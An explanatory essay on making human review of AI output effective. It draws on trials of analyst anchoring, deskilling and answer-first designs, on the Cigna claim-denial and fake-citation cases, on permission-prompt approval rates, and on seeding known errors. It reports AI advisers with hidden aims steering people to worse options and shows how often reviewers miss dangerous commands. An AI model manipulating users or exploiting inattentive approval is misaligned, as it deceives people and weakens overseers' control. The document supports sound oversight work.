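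Arguably, nothing went wrong. The agent argued honestly for defensible options, and it is reasonable to change your mind when you hear a good argument. Many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet about how to weight farms. A new employee who took a colleague's advice on the same question wouldn't seem to have given up their own judgement. The trial had no group advised by a person, so it can't show that an AI sways experts more than a colleague would. The Greek teachers described earlier stayed close to a wrong mark even when they thought a colleague had given it.

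The problem with this reading is that the agent would have argued just as readily for the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way, and most of the analysts would have accepted that too. Someone who has weighed both sides should usually reach the same answer whichever side they hear first. These analysts mostly heard one side, because the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

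Finding advice reasonable is also weak evidence that it was good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or personal problems. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an option designed to be worse. These two raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five to eight times, yet in the financial scenarios 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful. Unlike the agent in the analysts' trial, these advisers had a dishonest purpose, but the people they misled had little sense of it.

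Each of the analyst's choices may have been reasonable even though the analyst's own judgement did little to determine it. Whether that matters depends on what the organisation wanted. It got a competent analysis, probably with fewer mistakes. But if the board hired the analyst for an independent view of what should count as success, it mostly got the agent's view, presented as the analyst's.

### Why several approvals may amount to one

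An organisation might try to solve this by asking more people. Suppose three analysts review the same question, each with an agent built on the same model, which favours option A, and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time. All three will agree about 64% of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³). If a separate coin flip had set each agent's preference, they would all agree only 25% of the time. The board might take the three experts' agreement as strong support for option A, when most of it came from one model's preference. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI.

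An AI model doesn't always use the same method each time it repeats an analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 for a typical human team.

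The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the 91% figure. Claude Code could report dozens of models for the immigration question, whereas the cooperative needed one answer on each choice. Even with that variety, Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs. When the agents combined several survey questions into one measure of support, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, apparently because they chose a more uniform set of questions. If that is right, a second review may not be fully independent even if it uses another company's model.

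A shared instruction can also push every report in the same direction. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code a neutral prompt, it concluded in 10% of runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When they told it to look for supportive results, the figure rose to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. An employer that put such an instruction in everyone's standard prompt could reverse a whole department's conclusions, even if all the numbers in the reports were correct.

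Running the model again does not replace a second opinion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's output can differ between runs with identical settings. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had four models analyse the same data, deliberately using a setting that makes output more variable. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the conclusions in that work varied about as much as those of human analysts, but the choice of model and the persona in the prompt could steer them. Repeated runs can show how consistently a model chooses an option, but not whether a person with different priorities would choose it too.

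### Asking first, or arguing both sides

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the person's view before giving their own, or present the best case for each option, though their trial tested neither approach.

Asking first would at least leave a record of what the person thought before the AI weighed in, so a manager could see how often people switched. It might not stop them from switching. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's influence was still 53 points, compared with 72 overall. Those analysts had volunteered a view, too, and people who must produce one on demand may hold it less firmly. (Studies of asking first in tasks with right answers are a separate matter, because there the person's first view can be right or wrong.)

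Presenting both cases addresses the problem more directly, since the analysts rarely heard the other side. But the same model would write both cases, and it could easily write a better one for the option it usually picks. A busy analyst might also skip to the end and ask which option the agent recommends. Researchers could test whether presenting both cases helps by repeating the coin-flip trial with both on the screen and measuring how far the 72 points fall.

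For a data analysis, a simpler remedy is to have an agent run the analysis under every combination of choices. Four choices with two options each give only 16 combinations. Turner wants to be able to explain how his conclusions might change under the alternatives before he puts his name to an analysis. The analyst could show the board how many of the 16 estimates reach its threshold and which choices determine whether they do. If the answer depends on whether productivity means yield per hectare or yield per dollar, the analyst should ask the board which one it cares about.

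The benefits agency can't test 16 versions of a real case, such as one in which a claimant's parent is dying. In a "good cause" case, the caseworker should write down her decision and reasons after hearing the claimant and before opening the AI's draft. If she changes her mind after reading the draft, she can add what changed it. If the agency wants a second opinion, it should ask a colleague who hasn't seen the draft.

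## Organising review so that errors are found

A manager setting up the whole review process has to choose the reviewer first. Having the caseworker decide before she opens the AI's draft only determines the order of the steps.

### Who reviews

The obvious reviewer is someone who could do the work without the AI. Experience helps, though the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* showed that it isn't enough. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, notes that junior doctors gain the most from a correct alert and can lose the most from an incorrect one. If a benefits agency gives AI drafts to its newest caseworkers because the drafts help them most, someone senior should recheck more of their letters, since those caseworkers are also the least able to recognise a bad draft.

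Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from an approval. A team leader whose bonus depends on how many letters go out is a poor choice, however well they know the rules.

A good reviewer may also get worse after months of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI to point out such growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a large drop for experienced doctors over a few months. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

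Later evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite work linking sustained AI use to weaker vigilance and critical thinking, but some of it relies on self-reports, and one study measured brain connectivity while people wrote essays. They also cite software developers who felt distant from code that an AI had written for them, which is a different problem because developers can keep their programming skills and still not know a particular program.

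The usual remedy for skill loss is regular work without the AI. Suppose each caseworker at the invented agency reviews 2,000 letters a month and also writes 20 from scratch, at half an hour each. The writing takes ten hours, or 6% of their working time. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so the agency would have to check whether 20 letters keep its staff competent. New caseworkers need more practice because they are still learning the skill.

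### What the reviewer sees

Many systems show an explanation beside each answer, in the hope that a bad explanation will expose a bad answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, 8% of the answers from people who saw explanations identified the right ingredient, compared with 49% of the answers from people working without AI.

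The explanations compared the carbohydrates and flavour of possible replacements, which was no help if the AI was replacing the wrong ingredient. To notice that, people had to compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph. It helps to compare the effort of checking with what people gain from it, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) does. A link that opens the tenancy agreement at the date the lodger moved out saves the caseworker a search, while a paragraph about how the law treats lodgers gives her more to read.

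Confidence displays have a mixed record. In Buçinca's experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no clear difference. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, however, doctors did better when they saw a reliability rating for each recommendation. But a high rating on a wrong letter gives the caseworker a reason to skip checking it. General warnings take less effort to provide, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the AI's influence on non-experts doing a simulated medical task. Skitka's students, though, knew their aid could fail and still followed it.

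Linking each claim to its source probably helps reviewers find errors, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of summarising a web-browsing AI agent's work for the people checking it: a flowchart of its steps, an answer with citations, and a list of the task's requirements. The 12 participants found the most errors with the list of requirements, fewer with citations, and the fewest with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart mostly shows the process.

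The researchers then built an interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is a concern because a caseworker who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague.

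The right checklist question can lead the reviewer to a document the AI never opened, which is something else a citation can't do. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which checklists and similar prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. But the wording of the questions matters, because reviewers can check work and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) used similar shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

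A caseworker can tick "Is the income correct?" without looking at anything. These questions are harder to answer from the draft alone:

- What is the date of the latest payslip in the file, and what amount does it show?
- Who lives in the household now, and which document says so?
- What income would you expect this household to have that the draft doesn't mention?

The third question is meant to catch omissions. A list of thirty questions would take longer than the review, and staff would soon learn to fill it in from memory. The agency should therefore keep only questions about errors that have occurred or would do serious harm.

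### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

If a draft pulls reviewers towards its answer, having them answer first should help, and several experiments supported this. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's, and could then revise it, were the most accurate, though the gain was small.

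Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some participants answered before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. No method was clearly better than the others, so answering first may have worked mainly by stopping people from quickly accepting the suggestion. But across all the meals, the extra thinking made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%), because people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

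Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found the same trade-off among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs, either with the AI's findings on the screen from the start or recording their own findings before seeing the AI's. Those who recorded their own first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Going first took no more time, but it anchored the radiologists to their own findings, which was a disadvantage because the AI was more accurate than they were.

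*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a different weakness, which is that people can abandon correct judgments after seeing the AI's answer. In one experiment, 150 people used witness statements to judge how likely defendants were to be guilty. In one of the three cases, the AI's answer contradicted the statements. On that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. After the first group saw the AI's answer, the share who were right fell to 43%, not clearly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. A second experiment with 260 people ended the same way.

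Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 settled on "medium" probability of guilt, the option between the AI's answer and the right one. This compromise ruined many good judgements, even though compromising feels prudent.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the best comparison so far of the two sequences for language models. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who gave their own first.

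The doctor's answers also anchored the AI. Its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them along with the case, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. An agency that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the caseworker's answer from the AI as well.

### The heart-sound trial

In the hardest test, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down. The researchers recruited 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, it was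 right on 90% of the sounds in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound wave also didn't match the recording.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Accuracy fell in both groups, from 81% overall in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, the group that answered first got 52% correct, against 65% for the other group. The researchers had expected the group that answered first to resist the failing AI better.

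The gap between the groups is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each person classified only ten sounds per block and scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance would produce a gap this large in the last block about 9% of the time. But the trial provides no evidence that answering first protects people from a failing AI.

Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they had the skill to contradict the AI but deferred to it instead. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they believed the 96% figure and blamed themselves for the disagreements. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

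Real malfunctions may be less abrupt, and a doctor with a patient in the room has more information than a recording provides. Still, this trial and Agudo's experiments both suggest that asking reviewers for a first answer can produce a good judgement, but that they can abandon it if they revise it alone with the AI's answer in view.

So the agency should keep the first answer and send serious disagreements to someone else. It can also track how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on 30% of sounds when it was 90% accurate, and on 75% when it was always wrong. A supervisor watching the disagreement rate would see the breakdown that nearly all the participants missed.

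If caseworkers worked out every letter before reading the draft, the agency would lose most of the time the AI saves. For a routine letter, the caseworker could enter one figure from the file, such as monthly income, before the draft appears. She should reach a full decision first only where a wrong answer would do severe harm or the case is a judgement call.

### How many letters an hour

A full-time caseworker at the invented agency works about 10,000 minutes a month, and the agency has 10,000 letters to review each month, so each extra minute per letter requires about one more caseworker. Caseworkers also take breaks, attend training and talk to claimants, so the table also shows the staff required if these activities take a quarter of their time.

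| Minutes per letter | Hours a month | Staff, reading only | Staff, with other duties | Cost of reading time | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 333 | 2 | 2.7 | $6,000 | 49% |
| 5 | 833 | 5 | 6.7 | $15,000 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,667 | 10 | 13.3 | $30,000 | 79% |

The last column shows the share of errors the caseworker would have to catch at each speed to make the review as worthwhile as a five-minute one that catches 60%. It is based on the earlier figures of 4% of drafts wrong and $200 of harm per wrong letter. If she still caught 55% in two minutes, the shorter review would be better. In ten minutes she would have to catch 79%, which is unlikely if most of the remaining errors are omissions.

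Most agencies don't choose the minutes, though. They have a fixed staff, and the time per letter is whatever remains:

minutes per letter = (staff × reading minutes per person) / letters

If seven caseworkers each have 7,500 minutes a month to review 10,000 letters, they can spend 5.25 minutes on each letter. If AI makes letters so easy to produce that the agency sends 25,000 a month, that falls to 2.1 minutes. Nobody has decided to weaken the review, and the procedure still requires a caseworker to check every letter. It would be better for the caseworkers to read only the 2,000 doubtful drafts, spending about 26 minutes on each, and for the agency to admit that nobody reads the rest.

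Daily targets do similar damage, because reviewers can meet them fastest by approving outputs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny, enforcing breaks, and rotating people between reviewing and other work. These are sensible precautions against fatigue, but the agency would have to find out how long its caseworkers can read before they start missing errors.

### What happens when the reviewer objects

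In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. An official who changes its rating needs a second person to validate the change, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The validation rule may not be why they disagree so rarely, since officials usually don't know how often the system is wrong.

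Such a rule makes sense because reviewers sometimes change correct outputs. The agency can keep that protection and make it fairer by sending a random share of approvals to the same second person, so that reviewers may also have to explain why they approved a letter.

Agudo and colleagues suggest a larger change, in which the person decides, the AI looks for mistakes in that decision, and a third party settles any conflict. This suits a refusal or a fraud accusation better than 10,000 routine letters, because the person still does most of the work the AI was meant to save.

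A second independent reviewer is simpler, but often isn't worth the money. Suppose two caseworkers each catch 60% of errors and spoil 0.5% of correct letters, and either can change a letter. If their mistakes are unrelated, they miss 64 of the 400 errors and spoil about 96 good letters. The agency then sends 160 wrong letters, compared with 208 with one reviewer. Preventing those 48 wrong letters avoids $9,600 of harm, but the second reading costs $15,000. A second reading is worth its cost only when a wrong letter does more than about $310 of harm on average, so the agency should reserve it for letters that stop a payment. Even for those letters, the gain may be smaller, because two people reading the same draft tend to miss the same things. The second reviewer should therefore start from the file, without the first reviewer's notes.

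Someone also has to act on the pattern of objections. A caseworker who corrects the same mistake every day can't repair the system that produces it. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice a malfunction across many patients. One named person at the agency should have the authority to stop the AI's drafts when objections rise. That person should also tell caseworkers what happened to their objections, because people who never hear back will probably stop objecting.

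### When the AI product gets in the way

An agency can control its own staffing and forms, but not the design of software it buys. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make effective oversight harder because users have to do their own work while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and presents them in whatever form suits the agent. It also interrupts for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

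Suppose the agency buys an agent that opens the file, looks up the rent, calculates the payment and writes the letter, but requires approval at six points. A caseworker handling 100 letters a day would click "approve" 600 times. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the developer define in advance what the agent may do alone, and require explicit verification only before consequential steps, such as stopping a payment. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together. At important moments, it would prompt the caseworker to say what evidence would change their mind, or let them record a decision before showing its own.

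In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) make recommendations to both the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it live and from steering it. The distinction matters to buyers because a product can be good for one of these tasks and useless for another. For example, a complete log helps an auditor who has an afternoon to read it, but is little help to a caseworker who has a minute to decide whether to let the agent continue.

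Mitchell and colleagues distinguish adapting to agents from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. People do adapt, but the developers in Dhanorkar's study did so by trusting the tests, which made their work quicker without improving their checks. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but these aren't enough, because no screen design will help someone who has been approving things for seven hours.

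The proposed remedies are more a research programme than a set of proven methods. One of them, recording a decision first, was proposed in August 2026, three months before the heart-sound trial found no benefit from it. Developers also have a commercial reason to resist the remedies, since people may prefer products that don't make them stop and think. The case for fewer and better-chosen interruptions is stronger. A buyer can test it before signing a contract by having a few caseworkers use the agent for a full day on old cases with known errors.

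## Testing whether reviewers examine what they approve

A trial on old cases shows how well caseworkers review when they know it is a trial, but not how they review eight months later, on an ordinary afternoon with 60 letters still to read. To find that out, many organisations look at the share of drafts that reviewers approve without changes, which their software already reports.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

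At the invented benefits agency, caseworkers approve about 97% of drafts unchanged. Good drafts would produce that figure, and so would caseworkers who hardly look. Suppose for simplicity that caseworkers never spoil a correct letter. Three very different agencies could then report the same approval rate:

| Drafts that are wrong | Errors the caseworkers catch | Drafts approved unchanged | Wrong letters sent, out of 10,000 |
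|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 97% | 300 |
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 2,700 |

The approval rate is more informative once the agency knows from an audit how many drafts are wrong. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a caseworker who reviews 2,000 letters in a month sees about 80 wrong ones. If she changes none of them, her review isn't working, whatever the reason.

### Signs in the records

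Review time is the easiest thing to check. A 300-word letter takes about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a normal pace for an adult, and the caseworker also has to open the file. A caseworker who approves the letter after eight seconds can't have read it all. But a minimum based on reading every word could be too strict, because an experienced caseworker knows the standard paragraphs and reads only the parts that vary. The agency could time a few careful caseworkers and treat any approval faster than the fastest of theirs as suspect.

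The agency should count the approvals that were too quick for a real review, because an average can hide them. If half the letters take ten seconds and the other half take ten minutes, the average is about five minutes, which looks reasonable. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, since the caseworker may have been on the phone. Staff who know that the agency times them can also leave a letter open while they do something else. A log of which documents they opened is better evidence.

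Comparing reviewers helps if the agency assigns letters at random, so that nobody gets an easier pile. Seven caseworkers would each review about 1,430 letters a month and change about 41. Chance alone would usually keep each caseworker's count between 29 and 54. A caseworker who changes eight is probably missing errors, and one who changes 120 may be spoiling good letters. If letters also arrive in random order, the drafts are no better at four o'clock than at nine, so a rise in approvals towards the end of the shift suggests that caseworkers are tired or hurrying.

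Reviewers can also give a short reason for each decision, including approvals. "Income matches the March payslip" is useful because a supervisor can check it against the payslip. A reason is much weaker evidence of review if the same sentence appears on 400 letters or if it repeats the draft. Many of the analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial repeated the agent's arguments in this way. Recorded reasons could also help the agency show a court that people were really involved in its decisions.

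### Cigna's claim denials

Timing records exposed a case in which reviewers approved decisions without examining them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a program used at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The program, which Cigna built long before today's language models, compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis, and flags the claims that don't match.

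Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the denials. Internal documents showed that they signed over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors didn't open the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

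Cigna should have been alarmed by the number of denials, even without the timings. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. Cigna had these figures, since it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. In its first letter, Cigna said only that the test wasn't medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. That was a poor reason, because the test is how doctors find a deficiency. An outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

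Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of complaints would not have shown that the denials were right.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In July it published a longer reply. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company said the tool covers about 50 common, low-cost services and pays correctly coded claims automatically. It said the rest go to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time, and that claims with the wrong code can be resubmitted.

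Cigna didn't explain in its reply how a doctor could individually review a claim in 1.2 seconds, and it didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. Many of the mismatches may well have been coding mistakes, as Cigna says, and a fast denial isn't necessarily wrong. But if the program's rule is good enough to decide alone, Cigna could defend it openly instead of relying on a doctor's signature, which implied to patients that someone had made a medical judgement.

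The courts haven't settled the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of a class action continue but dismissed the patients' claims for denied benefits, while allowing them to amend those claims. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by then, according to *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026).

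### Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Language models sometimes invent cases, and a lawyer who tried to look one up would quickly find that it didn't exist.

In a suit against Walmart, three lawyers signed a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) explains that one lawyer had drafted the motion with his firm's AI tool. The other two hadn't reviewed it and had apparently never received a copy. None of the three signatures reflected a review. The judge pointed out that the citations looked wrong even without looking up the cases, because they lacked page references and gave only a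 year instead of the full date.

In the federal case *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a check failed for a different reason. The lead lawyer had told her law clerk to "double confirm" the citations, but the clerk had used AI to do the research and was therefore checking their own work. A second lawyer then signed without reading the cases. The judge's staff found at least eight false citations, including inaccurate quotations and cases that didn't support the argument. The second lawyer has since arranged to receive every filing 48 hours before it is due, along with copies of the cases, which gives him time to check them.

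Large firms with formal procedures have the same problem. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm with more than 900 lawyers, told a judge that a secondary review had also missed the AI's inaccurate citations. The firm admitted that its AI policies hadn't prevented the error because staff hadn't followed them. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing applicants over similar mistakes. She admitted that she hadn't checked every citation sufficiently, and Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* reports that the court found she hadn't checked some at all.

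The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

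The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total large. His explanation is plausible, but it means the decline isn't evidence of better review, because if AI invents fewer cases, fewer invented cases reach the courts even when lawyers check nothing.

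Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show what share of lawyers check their citations. It includes almost only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fake citations that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has noticed. Subtler mistakes are also less likely to appear in it. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that rely on real decisions that a court later set aside, or that concede a point unnecessarily.

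### Anthropic's permission-prompt study

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing where the errors are. Anthropic arranged this for Claude Code, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that most of the commands were probably safe and routine, so the approval rate alone couldn't show whether users were reading them.

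Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

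The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one such command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have got through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, which could explain some of the drop. The drop is still steep, and it is consistent with attention fading as people approve one harmless prompt after another.

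Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, since people probably reject many sound plans because they want something else. But the gap suggests that people think more carefully when approving a plan than when approving a single step after dozens of others. An organisation could therefore add plans to the consequential steps that Mitchell and colleagues say a person should verify.

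The 97% also leaves out every command that users had told the software not to ask about. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. A benefits agency should look for similar shortcuts, such as a button that approves a whole page of letters, before it trusts its approval figures.

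The study has two serious limits. First, the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so a developer with access to a company's live database might review commands more carefully. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though, which should have made them more careful, and they still missed most of the dangerous commands. Second, Anthropic had reason to present human approval in a poor light, because it was justifying its plan to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

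Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm. The 13.6% figure is about developers and permission prompts, so it can't be applied to radiologists or caseworkers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

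### Planting known errors

The substituted command was a seeded error, a known error placed in the review queue to measure how often reviewers find such errors. Airports have used the method for 25 years. In Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US aviation officials describe a system that would insert fake images of guns and other threats while screeners X-rayed real bags, and record how the screeners responded. The officials also hoped the system would keep screeners alert. Real guns are so rare that screeners would otherwise seldom learn whether they can spot one.

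An agency that wants to do the same should start with the mistakes its auditors have found. It takes copies of closed cases with a known right answer and puts one error in each draft, keeping each type of error roughly as common as it is in real letters. If a quarter of real errors are omissions, a quarter of the seeded ones should be too. An error like a payment of $40,000 a week would be easy to catch and would inflate every reviewer's score. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends that airports use a large library of representative threats and account for how hard each image is, since a gun is harder to see from some angles or in a crowded bag. Similarly, a wrong income is harder to find in a sixty-page file than in a three-page one.

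The seeded letters have to look like all the others. They should arrive at random times through the normal queue, with complete files and current dates, and only the person running the test should know which they are. If caseworkers can recognise a test letter by its old case number, they will catch the test errors and miss the real ones. The agency should still tell caseworkers that it seeds errors, because they would probably find out anyway and knowing may keep them more alert.

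No seeded letter may reach a claimant, even if a caseworker approves it. The mailing system should hold every letter on the test list, and someone should confirm at the end of each day that the number held matches the number planted. Planting errors may be too dangerous where an approval takes effect at once, as with a drug order. A hospital could instead follow Anthropic and change only what the reviewer sees, or test its staff on a separate set of old cases, though they would know it was a test.

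Finally, the agency counts the planted errors that caseworkers corrected. A caseworker who changes a comma in a seeded letter hasn't caught anything. Suppose they corrected 30 of 50:

catch rate = 30 / 50 = 60%

With only 50 letters, chance can shift the result a good deal. The 95% interval for the share of errors caught runs from about 46% to 72%. If 10,000 letters contained 400 errors, reviewers would miss about 216 at the low end of that interval and about 112 at the high end. Planting 200 errors would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%.

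Fifty seeded errors are too few to judge individuals, because each of the seven caseworkers would get only about seven. Even if every caseworker caught 60% of errors on average, there would be about an even chance that at least one caught two or fewer. For this reason, the paper on airport screeners recommends pooling results until there are enough to analyse. If an agency disciplined a caseworker for an unlucky score after one month, the others would mostly learn to change more letters.

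A caseworker can also get a high catch rate by changing everything, so the agency needs the false-correction rate as well. Planting correct letters would be an inefficient way to measure it, because a caseworker with a rate of 0.5% would spoil only one in 200. Having a colleague recheck the letters that caseworkers changed is quicker. In the earlier example, the colleague should find that 48 of the 288 changes made a correct letter wrong.

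Seeding errors all year can show when reviewers tire. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to find fewer projected threats after ten minutes. The drop was 2% at first but grew faster as the shift went on. EU rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. An agency with a year of results from seeded errors could look for the point at which its own reviewers start to miss more of them.

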